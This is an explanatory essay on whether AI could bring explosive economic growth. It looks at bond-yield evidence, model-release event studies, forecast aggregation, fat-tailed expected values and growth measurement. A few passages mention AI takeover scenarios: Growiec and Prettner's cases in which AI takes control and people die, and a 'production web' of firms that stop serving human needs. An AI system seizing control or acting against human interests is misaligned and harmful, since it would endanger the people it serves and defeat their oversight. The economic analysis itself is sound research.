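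*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) gives evidence that growth and interest rates move together, based on a comparison of countries over the past few decades. Earlier researchers had mostly estimated real rates by subtracting a statistical estimate of future inflation from ordinary bond yields. The paper instead used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and added professional inflation forecasts for 89 countries. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecast by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.53 points on average, with a range of 0.2 to 1 point depending on the comparison.

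If the same ratio held for a jump from 2% to 30% growth, rates would rise by about 15 percentage points. But the data contain no jump close to that size. Chow and colleagues dropped cases in which expected growth changed by more than half a point between surveys, because those cases looked unreliable. Changes in expected growth also explained at most a tenth of the variation in rate changes, so rates depend on many other things.

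The evidence on extinction is less direct. Nobody has measured how its probability has changed, so Chow and colleagues rely on studies of individuals. In Malawi, for example, people began to save more and spend more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives.

Their 2023 post then calculates how particular AI timelines would affect the thirty-year real interest rate. They assume that transformative AI has a 15% chance of causing extinction and otherwise immediately raises growth from 1.8% to 30%. They take one set of arrival dates from Cotra's 2022 update of her forecast.

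| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the thirty-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | 3.1 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

The model gives a rate of 2.8% without AI and 5.9% with Cotra's dates. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%, and no real rate in their data had passed 5%. They concluded that investors were "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within ten years and were not giving it a high probability even within thirty to fifty years. Either investors were right and AI forecasters should move their dates later, or investors were wrong and anyone who recognized this could profit by betting that rates would rise.

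### How much a thirty-year bond can rule out

In this model, the chance that AI turns out badly has little effect on interest rates. Raising it from 0% to 100% increases the thirty-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. This is because an extra dollar would be worth nothing to people if they were dead, and almost nothing after a couple of decades of 30% growth had made them rich.

This also limits how far AI can raise the rate. Let P be the chance that AI brings either explosive growth or extinction within thirty years. At worst, a thirty-year bond is worthless in those futures. If it keeps its usual value in all the others, its price falls by at most the fraction P, and the yearly rate rises by at most about

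−ln(1 − P) / 30.

Cotra's dates imply a 63% chance of transformative AI within thirty years, which would raise the interest rate by at most 3.3 points, close to the 3.1 in the table. Davidson's tree implies a 28% chance that explosive growth starts this century. Even if all of that probability fell within the next thirty years, it would raise the rate by at most 1.1 points. The Metaculus forecasts imply roughly even odds by 2050, which would add at most 2.3 points.

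Real rates have risen since 2022. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on March 31, Halperin put the thirty-year rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years. That is 1.15 percentage points above its level at the end of 2022. If AI explained the whole increase, the model would imply about a 20% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. Halperin thinks central banks' fight against inflation is a more likely cause.

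Nobody knows what the interest rate would be without AI. Rachel (2025) estimates that the natural real rate, the one the economy would settle at once temporary disturbances had passed, is now between 0% and 1.2%. In his model it falls slowly, but AI could raise it, as could deglobalisation or a lasting fall in what investors will pay for safety. The uncertainty about this baseline is as large as the effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI, so we can't tell from the level of rates whether investors see a 20% chance or none. We can rule out that investors generally hold much more confident views, because the rate would be above 15% if they believed there was an even chance of explosive growth or extinction within five years.

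Low rates are therefore compatible with Davidson's odds for the century, but not with a widespread belief that AI will arrive by 2028 and transform the economy soon afterwards. Rates alone don't show whether investors doubt the arrival date or the economic effect. The median economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues expects growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s after rapid AI progress, instead of 2.5%. With θ at 1, an investor who agreed and was certain that such AI was coming would want only about one percentage point more interest. Halperin thinks that growth above 10% would show up clearly in rates, while growth of 5% would be hard to detect.

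### A race to own the machines

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, argues that rates could rise much further than the Ramsey rule implies, because people would compete to own the AI that replaces them. His model works as follows:

1. Each year, transformative AI has some chance of arriving. He takes the yearly chances either from Cotra or from the Metaculus question on AGI, and smooths them with a fitted curve.
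2. When it arrives, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year, and AI takes over all human work.
3. Households divide the income from that work according to their wealth at the time. A household's share is proportional to (k/K)^λ, where k is the capital it owns and K is the average.

If λ is 0, everyone gets an equal share of the income, and the model matches Chow and colleagues' model with the risk of extinction removed. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more of the income. The table shows real interest rates in the first year, long before most of the possible arrival dates.

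| Importance of wealth | One-year rate, Cotra | Thirty-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | Thirty-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 3.1% | 7.2% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| λ = 1 | 9.9% | 12.2% | 16.3% | 12.5% |
| λ = 2 | 10.5% | 12.9% | 17.7% | 14.1% |
| λ = 4 | 10.9% | 13.3% | 18.5% | 15.4% |

With λ at 0, the one-year rate stays near 3% because it has to match the return on existing machinery, which changes slowly. When λ is above 0, owning capital also brings a claim on future AI income, so bonds, which bring no such claim, have to pay much more interest to attract buyers. Households save more to get ahead of each other, but none of them do because all households in the model start out equally rich and make the same choices.

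With λ at 1, households initially save about 80% of economic output. Maresca calls this extreme and suggests that a model with borrowing limits, differing beliefs and gradual automation would give more plausible figures. Real households save far less, which suggests either that they don't expect such AI or that they don't expect wealth to determine who benefits from it.

The high bond rates also depend on counting only capital as wealth. If government bonds gave their owners an equal claim on AI income, bonds would have to pay only the same return as capital. In the model, that return falls as people save more, so competition to own AI would then lower interest rates.

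Another weakness of the Metaculus columns is that they use the date of AGI as the start date for 30% growth. Metaculus forecasters give only a 58% chance of even one year of such growth within 15 years of human-level AI.

### What happens to bonds when a new model comes out

If investors expect AI to speed up growth, good news about AI should raise interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found the opposite. They looked at yields on American government bonds around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

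To check whether this was luck, they compared the result with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After adjusting for the number of bonds they examined, they put the chance of such an extreme result at 4% for a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, and at 13% for a window of 30. Yields fell mainly around the 17 dates when the median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved earlier, and changed little around the other 13.

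A simple version of the growth model gives two possible explanations, and neither is convincing. One is that each release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases that adds up to 1.5 points, most of the normal growth rate, yet economists surveyed at the end of the period still expected 2.5% growth. The other is that each release lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Those reductions total 2.9 points, so investors would have had to put the chance at 2.9% a year or more in 2022, but long-term rates were too low then for them to have believed that. Andrews and Farboodi also find these effects surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

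The choice of releases may matter more than the choice of theory. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated an earlier version of the study with 47 models, including 23 open ones, which anyone can download and run. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around a typical closed release and rose by about 0.1 points around a typical open one. Together, the releases had almost no effect. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later. Open and closed models use similar technology, so perhaps investors care about who will profit from it. But with so few releases, the dates may have coincided with other news. These studies are weak evidence about what investors expect from AI, though they prompted economists to explain how good news could lower rates.

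### Why faster growth might lower rates

The Ramsey rule assumes that everyone shares in the growth. Suppose instead that a worker sees a 10% chance that AI will halve her income next year, and otherwise expects it to grow 2%. With θ at 1 and ρ at 1%, the exact formula gives a real interest rate of −6.7%. She would accept losing 6.7% of her savings to have the rest available if AI halved her income. If people like her set the price of safe bonds, AI could lower interest rates even while making the world richer.

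Maresca has since built a model along these lines. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in the model rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares grows from 6% to over 20%. Maresca has now derived both very high and very low interest rates from the prospect of transformative AI, mainly by changing his assumptions about who owns what.

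Chow and colleagues anticipated the objection about inequality. They argued that asset prices roughly reflect investors' views weighted by wealth, so people who expected to become extremely rich would dominate the market and would not want to save. They also argued that the economy could not grow by 30% a year without most people benefiting. The first argument is weaker if the rich save more of what they gain, as they tend to do today. The second depends on governments or markets spreading the gains, but in Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario for AGI, wages fall by about 85%.

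Public debt could also reverse the effect. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, an article by Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron in the newsletter The Two Cents, says that faster growth raises tax revenue far more than it raises spending. If productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the American government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion on programmes such as pensions and health care. Good news about AI therefore makes government debt safer, and investors may accept a lower yield on it. Kung and colleagues estimate that an extra 0.1 points of growth could lower yields by 0.7 points, though elsewhere they give 1.01 points for the same case.

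Andrews and Farboodi tested this idea by looking at the cost of insuring against an American default, which should fall if the debt becomes safer. They found no strong pattern. The mechanism also matters less as growth gets faster, because better public finances can remove only the part of a yield that compensates for risk, perhaps one or two percentage points, while the Ramsey rule would add 28 points for growth of 30%.

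Some kinds of growth might not affect interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can mean different things. Chow and colleagues accept a version of this. If AI kept inventing things that people badly wanted, such as cures for ageing, an extra dollar would stay valuable however rich people became, so they would still have reason to save. The same would hold if people cared only about how their living standards compared with everyone else's. Expected extinction would raise rates in both cases.

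### Whether the believers can move the market

Even if few investors have thought seriously about explosive growth, Chow and colleagues argue that only some would need to act on it to correct bond prices. They estimated that if interest rates were three percentage points too low, investors could together make at least $1 trillion by betting against US government bonds. Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, had written that he was making such a bet.

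So far the bet would have paid off, because the rise from 1.6% to 2.75% cuts the price of an inflation-linked bond with twenty years to run by about a fifth. But the bet pays only if other investors change their minds in time. Someone who expects AI to take off suddenly in 2035 might have to hold the position for nine years, with losses along the way, and collect nothing if the result is extinction. Buying shares in AI companies is an easier way to bet on a boom, but it does little to correct interest rates.

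People who expect AI to make them rich or kill them could also borrow money and spend it now. That would push up rates without anyone having to wait for other investors to agree. But most can't borrow much, because a bank that doesn't share their expectations will lend only against their current income.

AI companies are borrowing to build data centres, and Halperin thinks this is probably raising interest rates already. He mentions a Meta bond of about $27 billion, which he believes was the largest ever from a company with a good credit rating. A rise in rates during a building boom doesn't show that investors expect explosive growth, because lenders may expect only that Meta will repay them. But rates have stayed low, within their historical range, despite this extra borrowing, which strengthens the evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth.

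## How the methods treat extreme outcomes and doubtful models

The estimates so far range from 0.3% to over 90%, but they are for different events. The table lists them, with conditional forecasts in the "if it arrives" column and unconditional ones in the "overall" column.

| Forecast | Event | Where and when | AI assumed | If it arrives | Overall | Treatment of the tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
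| Davidson's tree | Growth per person above 30% for over ten years | World, starting by 2100 | Virtual worker by 2080 | 60% | 28% | Judged branch by branch |
| Roodman's model | A year above 30% | World, by 2065 | None | – | 90% | Output can become infinite |
| Growth multiplier model | A year above 30% | World, by 2093 | None | – | 50% | Past jumps in growth, redrawn at random |
| Christensen and colleagues | Growth per person averaging at least 5.1% | World, to 2100 | None stated | – | 0.3% | Normal curve |
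| Erdil and Besiroglu | A year above 30% | World, by 2100 | AI that can do nearly all work | 33–66% | 22%, with Davidson's arrival odds | Judged after nine objections |
| GATE | Growth above 30% | World, any date | AI limited by computing power | No probability | No probability | One path per run |
| Metaculus, conditional question | A year above 30% | World, within 15 years of the AI | Human-level AI | 58% | 48–51% by 2050, with the site's AGI dates | Asked directly |
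| Metaculus, first 30% year | A year above 30% | World, by October 2059 | None stated | – | 50% | Percentiles of the date |
| Metaculus, highest growth | A year above 30% | World, by 2100 | None stated | – | Under 25% | Upper quartile |
| Metaculus, Caplan's bet | A year above 30% | World, by January 2043 | None stated | – | 15% | Asked directly |
| Manifold | A year above 30% | World, before 2043 | None stated | – | 45% | Market price |
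| Karger and colleagues, economists | Growth averaging over 10% | United States, 2045–2049 | Rapid scenario by 2030 | 5.0% | 0.9% | Average of normal curves |
| Karger and colleagues, AI experts | The same | The same | The same | 10.4% | 1.4% | The same |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | A year above 15% | World, by 2100 | None stated | – | 2.75% | Asked directly |
| 2022 tournament, experts | The same | The same | None stated | – | 19% | Asked directly |
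| Bond yields | 30% growth or extinction | World, within 20 years | Transformative AI | Certain, by assumption | 0% and 20% both fit | Low value on money after a boom |

Some of the differences disappear once the definitions match. Davidson, Metaculus forecasters, and Erdil and Besiroglu all put the odds of explosive growth at roughly 50–60% if AI can do nearly all human work. Most of the gap between Davidson's 28% and the even odds that Metaculus gives for 2059 comes from the AI timeline. With a 90% chance of a virtual worker by 2080, his tree gives 54%. The 0.3% is hardly comparable with the other figures because it refers to average growth over eighty years.

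The economists' 5% is harder to reconcile with the other estimates. The AI in their rapid scenario is at least close to a virtual worker, and their threshold is 10% growth rather than 30%. Their five-year window excludes earlier and later booms. But if Davidson's 60% is right and half of the booms are under way in the late 2040s, the chance of growth above 10% in those years is at least 30%, six times the economists' figure. So the economists expect less from the same AI. Definitions also can't explain why the answers to different Metaculus questions contradict one another.

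### An ordinary median and an extraordinary mean

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to growth near 2% a year, a 30% chance to growth near 6% and a 10% chance to growth near 30%. The mean is 0.6 × 2% + 0.3 × 6% + 0.1 × 30% = 6%. If growth varies around each of these rates with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the median is about 3%, because growth in the 2% scenario has an 84% chance of falling below 3%, and 84% of 60% is about 50%.

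If each rate lasts for twenty years, output grows by a factor of 1.5 in the slow branch, 3.2 in the middle one and 190 in the fast one. Expected output is

0.6 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 3.2 + 0.1 × 190 = 21 times today's level.

The fast branch supplies 91% of that total. At the median growth rate, output would be only 1.8 times today's.

The median also responds very little to the tail, so medians alone can hide a large change in a forecast. If the forecaster halves the chance of 30% growth and moves those five percentage points to the slow branch, the median drops from 3.0% to 2.7%, while expected output falls from 21 times today's level to 11.

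How much the tail should matter depends on the decision. Someone planning power stations needs to know about total output, but a household cares about how much that output benefits people, and extra money benefits the rich less. The table uses θ, the Ramsey rule's measure of this effect.

| Quantity averaged | Share that comes from the 30% branch |
|---|---|
| Annual growth rate | 50% |
| Output after twenty years | 91% |
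| Gain in welfare, θ = 1 | 47% |
| Gain in welfare, θ = 2 | 20% |

Even at θ = 2, a one-in-ten chance accounts for a fifth of the expected gain, and a median forecast would leave it out.

### What three percentiles can say

For growth in the late 2040s under rapid AI progress, the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave median 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of 1.0%, 3.5% and 7.0%. Someone who gives these answers thinks there is a 10% chance that growth will exceed 7%, so she can't put the chance of growth above 30% at more than 10%. Any more precise estimate depends on the curve that the researcher draws beyond the 90th percentile.

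A normal curve falls away extremely fast. A power law falls more slowly, and a forecaster can attach one at the 90th percentile:

P(growth above x) = 10% × (7% / x)^a, for x above 7%.

A lower a gives a heavier tail. Every curve in the table has the same 90th percentile.

| Curve above 7% | Chance of growth above 10% | Chance of growth above 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.5% | About 1 in 10^28 |
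| Power law, a = 3 | 3.4% | 0.13% |
| Power law, a = 2 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| Power law, a = 1 | 7.0% | 2.3% |
| A separate 9% chance of a boom above 30% | At least 9% | 9% |

The last row describes someone who expects either fairly ordinary growth or an explosion, with little in between. This view is common among people who take explosive growth seriously, and a normal curve can't represent it.

The 10% limit also applies only to what the forecaster believes. Davidson points out that people's 10th-to-90th percentile ranges usually contain the true value much less than 80% of the time. Christensen and colleagues warned their experts about this and gave them three practice questions, but such warnings rarely fix the problem. If growth exceeds people's 90th percentiles 20% of the time, the limit on the odds of 30% growth rises to 20%.

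Karger and colleagues cut off the tails at 10% growth when they calculate variances, so that a few extreme forecasts can't dominate. The variance of the economists' overall forecast for the late 2040s is 4.7, but it would rise by about 6 if the 0.9% of probability above the cut-off were placed at 30% growth instead of 10%. Their finding that disagreement about AI contributes almost nothing to the variance therefore holds only for growth up to 10%, which excludes explosive growth.

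A survey can avoid most of these problems by asking directly for the probability of 30% growth, as the 2022 tournament did for 15%. People are bad at judging small probabilities, but their answers at least contain some information about the tail.

### Combining forecasters who disagree

Suppose growth can only be 3% or 35%. A sceptic gives 35% growth a 1% chance and an optimist gives it 60%. There are three common ways to combine their views:

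1. **Average the probabilities.** The chance of 35% growth is (1% + 60%) / 2 = 30.5%.
2. **Average the log odds.** The log odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is −4.60 for the sceptic and 0.41 for the optimist. The average is −2.09, which converts back to a probability of 11%.
3. **Average the percentiles.** Up to the 40th percentile, both forecasters say 3%. Between the 40th and the 99th, the sceptic says 3% and the optimist says 35%, for an average of 19%. Both say 35% only above the 99th percentile.

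| Method | Chance of growth above 30% | Mean growth | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 30.5% | 12.8% | 14.7 points |
| Average the log odds | 11% | 6.5% | 10.0 points |
| Average the percentiles | 1% | 12.8% | 8.1 points |

Averaging percentiles gives a 59% chance of 19% growth, which both forecasters consider impossible. The mean is the same as when averaging probabilities, but the spread is much smaller. In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013), Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler find that the two methods give equal means and that averaging percentiles always gives the lower variance. They test both methods on professional forecasts of GDP growth and inflation, and argue that the narrower forecast can be better.

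The evidence on the accuracy of averaged percentiles is mixed. *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) examined 49 studies in which experts had given percentiles. In 28 of them, a standard statistical test rejected the averaged percentiles as inaccurate. Averaging is sensible when forecasts differ by a percentage point or two, as economists' predictions of next year's GDP growth usually do. But when one forecaster expects ordinary growth and another expects explosive growth, the midpoint is a third scenario that nobody has argued for.

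The choice of how to combine experts' forecasts affects survey results in this field. Christensen and colleagues trimmed the extremes and then averaged their experts' percentiles. Karger and colleagues took the median of each percentile for their main results. Averaging the economists' probabilities instead raises the 90th percentile for the late 2040s under rapid AI progress from 7.0% to 8.4%.

Averaging log odds was slightly more accurate than averaging probabilities on about 850 resolved Metaculus forecasting questions. One reason may be that each forecaster knows something the others don't, and a very confident forecaster often has good evidence. But *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues against averaging log odds when someone has two experts and no idea which to trust. If one expert says 1% and the other says 10%, averaging log odds gives 3.2%, while averaging probabilities gives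 5.5%.

For explosive growth, averaging the probabilities seems better than averaging their log odds, because the disagreement is mostly about which model of the economy is right. If the models contradict each other, the law of total probability applies, with each model's answer weighted by the chance that the model is right. Averaging log odds also gives too much influence to a model that doesn't account for its own chance of being wrong. For example, Roodman's equation gives a chance of about 10^−69 that output never explodes. Averaging its log odds with those of someone who thinks an explosion has a 1% chance still gives a probability of nearly 100%.

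Averaging over models also shows how hard it is to justify very low odds. Suppose a forecaster gives the growth multiplier model a 1-in-10 chance of being right and thinks explosive growth is impossible otherwise. Her odds of explosive growth by 2093 are still 5%. To get below 0.1%, she would have to give the model less than a 1-in-500 chance of being right. Davidson would also vary the weights with the horizon, relying more on data since 1900 for the near future and increasingly on the longer record for later dates. GATE would count as a single model in such an average, because its structure is the same in every run.

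Davidson's range of 15–60% reflects how unsettled his own estimate is, not the spread of several models' answers.

### When the date and the effect are linked

Many calculations in this field multiply the chance that AI arrives by the chance that it then causes explosive growth. The result is wrong if both depend on a common cause that the forecaster ignores.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that machine intelligence is easy both to build and to apply. In that case, AI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2050 and then an 80% chance of causing explosive growth. If it is hard, the chances are 30% and 20%. The true odds are

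0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 35%.

Averaging first gives a 55% chance that AI arrives and a 50% chance of explosive growth, which multiply to only 27.5%. This is too low because AI's arrival would be evidence that it was easy to build, which should raise the probability of explosive growth given arrival from 50% to 64%. The correct answer is 55% times 64%, or about 35%.

The link can also be negative, for instance if AI arrives early only because the definition sets a low bar. If AI that meets a low bar has an 80% chance of arriving and then a 20% chance of causing explosive growth, and AI that meets a higher bar has chances of 30% and 80%, the true odds average 20% across the two cases. Assuming independence would again give 27.5%, which is now too high.

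Computing costs are a good reason to expect a positive link between earlier AI and faster growth. Cheaper chips bring AI sooner in timelines like Cotra's, and they also make digital workers cheaper. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect growth after full automation to approach the rate at which the world accumulates computing hardware, which they put at 20–30% a year. If that rate is higher, AI would probably come sooner and growth would be faster once it came.

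The same problem comes up when combining different people's forecasts. If an optimist gives 90% for arrival and 80% for the effect, and a sceptic gives 30% and 10%, their overall odds are 72% and 3%, which average 37.5%. Averaging the arrival odds and the effect odds separately, then multiplying, gives 27%. Among economists, the link between expecting AI soon and expecting a large effect seems weak. Karger and colleagues found that those who gave the rapid scenario above-average odds forecast only slightly higher growth than the rest, and that the two groups' forecasts overlapped heavily. The link may be stronger on a public platform, where people who expect AI soon may also expect the most from it. The 22% in the table combines Erdil and Besiroglu's view of the effect with Davidson's view of the date, so it could be too high or too low.

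### When the expected value does not exist

The earlier mixture gives a finite expected output because its fastest branch stops near 30%. A curve with no upper limit may not. Under the power law with a = 2, when a very high growth rate doubles, the chance of exceeding it falls by a factor of four, but output after twenty years rises about a millionfold. Each doubling adds more to expected output than the one before, so the total is infinite. A normal curve fitted to the same three percentiles from the median economist gives an expected output after twenty years of about 2.4 times today's level.

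Roodman's model has this problem too. It gives even odds that output will be infinite by 2047, so expected output that year is infinite, and would be even if the odds were one in a billion.

The best-known result of this kind is about losses. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved what economists call the dismal theorem. The argument has four steps:

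1. Future consumption is uncertain, and so is the size of the uncertainty. In Weitzman's example, nobody knows how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases.
2. A forecaster has only n past observations from which to estimate the spread of outcomes, so she can't rule out a very large spread. Averaging over all the possible spreads gives a fat tail. If y is the logarithm of future consumption relative to today's, the probability density falls only as |y|^−(n+k) for very negative y, where k depends on her beliefs before she saw the data.
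3. An extra dollar is worth more to poorer people. At consumption c its value is c^(−θ), which grows exponentially as y falls.
4. Exponential growth eventually outpaces any power, so the expected value of an extra dollar in the future is infinite.

With θ at 2, each tenfold fall in consumption makes a dollar worth a hundred times more. For the average value of a dollar to stay finite, each further tenfold fall has to be less than a hundredth as likely as the last. If y follows a normal curve, the probabilities eventually fall that fast. If the density of y falls only as the fourth power, a ten-billionfold fall in consumption is still about two-thirds as likely as a billionfold fall. More data makes the tail thinner, but with any finite number of observations, the value of a dollar eventually rises faster than the probability falls, so the average is infinite.

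Taken literally, the dismal theorem implies that people should give up almost anything today for a guaranteed dollar in the future. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replies that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which exclude a wide range of uncertain situations. Other critics note that even if the first dollar saved has infinite value, the second may not. Once people have put aside a guaranteed reserve, consumption can't fall below it, and the expected value of saving another dollar becomes finite.

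Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, doubts that anyone can guarantee such a reserve, since a catastrophe severe enough to matter might destroy it too. He shows that without the guarantee, the theorem can apply to whole policies. In his climate example, welfare is finite only if θ is below 1.5 with a standard damage formula, or below about 1.15 with the steeper damage that Weitzman estimated. Economists often use higher values of θ.

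Millner is more persuaded by critics who object to the formula for welfare. The usual formula, in which an extra dollar is worth c^(−θ) to someone with consumption c, can't limit both the gain from unlimited wealth and the loss from a fall towards zero. If θ is above 1, unlimited wealth has a finite value but a fall towards zero is infinitely bad. If θ is below 1, the reverse is true, and if θ is exactly 1, neither has a limit. Millner shows that a slightly more general formula keeps welfare finite even with fat tails, and that for plausible settings the far tail then has little effect on policy.

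Weitzman also accepts that a usable analysis needs a limit. He proposes to set it by asking how much consumption people would give up to reduce the risk of losing civilisation, much as governments put a value on a statistical life. The result then depends heavily on a number that nobody can measure reliably. Limiting each person's welfare may not be enough either. Millner shows that adding up welfare across people with different attitudes to risk can still give an unlimited total, because the few who fear catastrophe most can dominate it.

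A limit is easier to justify for growth forecasts, since no economy can produce infinite output, but the choice of limit strongly affects the result. In the mixture of 2%, 6% and 30% growth, if the fast branch falls back to 2% after ten years, expected output after twenty years drops from 21 times today's level to 3.5 times. An expected value is therefore little use unless the forecaster says how long the boom lasts and what stops it, while the probability of a boom doesn't depend on either.

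### Stagnation and catastrophe

Davidson's published odds are 40% for slow growth and 30% for explosive growth. Incomes would roughly double in 75 years at 1% annual growth and more than quadruple at 2%, so the slower rate would leave people in 2100 with less than half the income they would otherwise have.

Expected output barely reflects the odds of stagnation, so a forecaster has to report them separately. If growth in the slow branch of the mixture were 0.5% instead of 2%, the most likely future would be much worse, but expected output after twenty years would fall by only about 1%.

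Adding a 5% chance of extinction to the mixture lowers expected output by 5%. Someone who cared only about expected output would accept that risk if it raised the chance of 30% growth from 10% to 10.6%.

Growiec and Prettner calculate what a planner acting for all of humanity would choose. In their good scenario, AI shares human goals and the economy grows as fast as its stock of machines. In their bad scenarios, AI takes control and people die, either at once or later. With realistic aversion to risk, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small chance of extinction, and might prefer not to build such AI if the risk can't be removed. This conclusion changes only if welfare can rise without limit as people get richer. If risk aversion (θ) is 2, for example, doubling someone's income gives her half the benefit that infinite income would, so no boom could make up for a large risk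 of death. Growiec and Prettner assume that energy and other inputs will not limit growth, so their result is about how to value explosive growth and can't be used to estimate how likely it is.

A boom could also hurt workers. Assuming rapid AI progress, the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave, on average, about a 14% chance that fewer than 45% of American adults will be working or looking for work in 2050. That is nearly three times the chance they gave to growth above 10%.

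Output per person can rise even in a disaster. If a catastrophe killed half the world's population and cut output by a third, output per person would rise by 33%. Millner makes a related criticism of climate economists, who usually judge outcomes by average welfare and so give no weight to the number of people alive. A question about growth per person should therefore also require total output to reach a new high.

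### Output that the statistics miss

Statisticians measure growth by adding up spending and removing the effect of price changes. This is difficult when a product improves very quickly. If AI services make up 5% of spending, their price falls by 99% in a year and people use a hundred times as much of them, spending on them doesn't change. With nothing else changing, measured growth is about 26% if the statisticians record the whole price fall and zero if they miss it.

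Errors of this size would be unusual, and statisticians would probably correct some of them later. But the first published figure may decide a bet or a forecasting question. Statisticians could also make the opposite error by treating a new product as a cheaper version of an old one when buyers thought it was worse.

Even with perfect price data, forecasters would still have to decide whose output to count, as in Korinek's example of the human and AI islands. Growiec and Prettner quote a similar warning about a "production web" of companies that operate without people and stop serving human needs. If official figures included those companies, GWP could grow explosively while people became poorer, but the same events would count as stagnation if the figures covered only what people consume. Two forecasters who expect the same future could therefore disagree on the odds of explosive growth,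 with one putting them near 100% and the other near zero.
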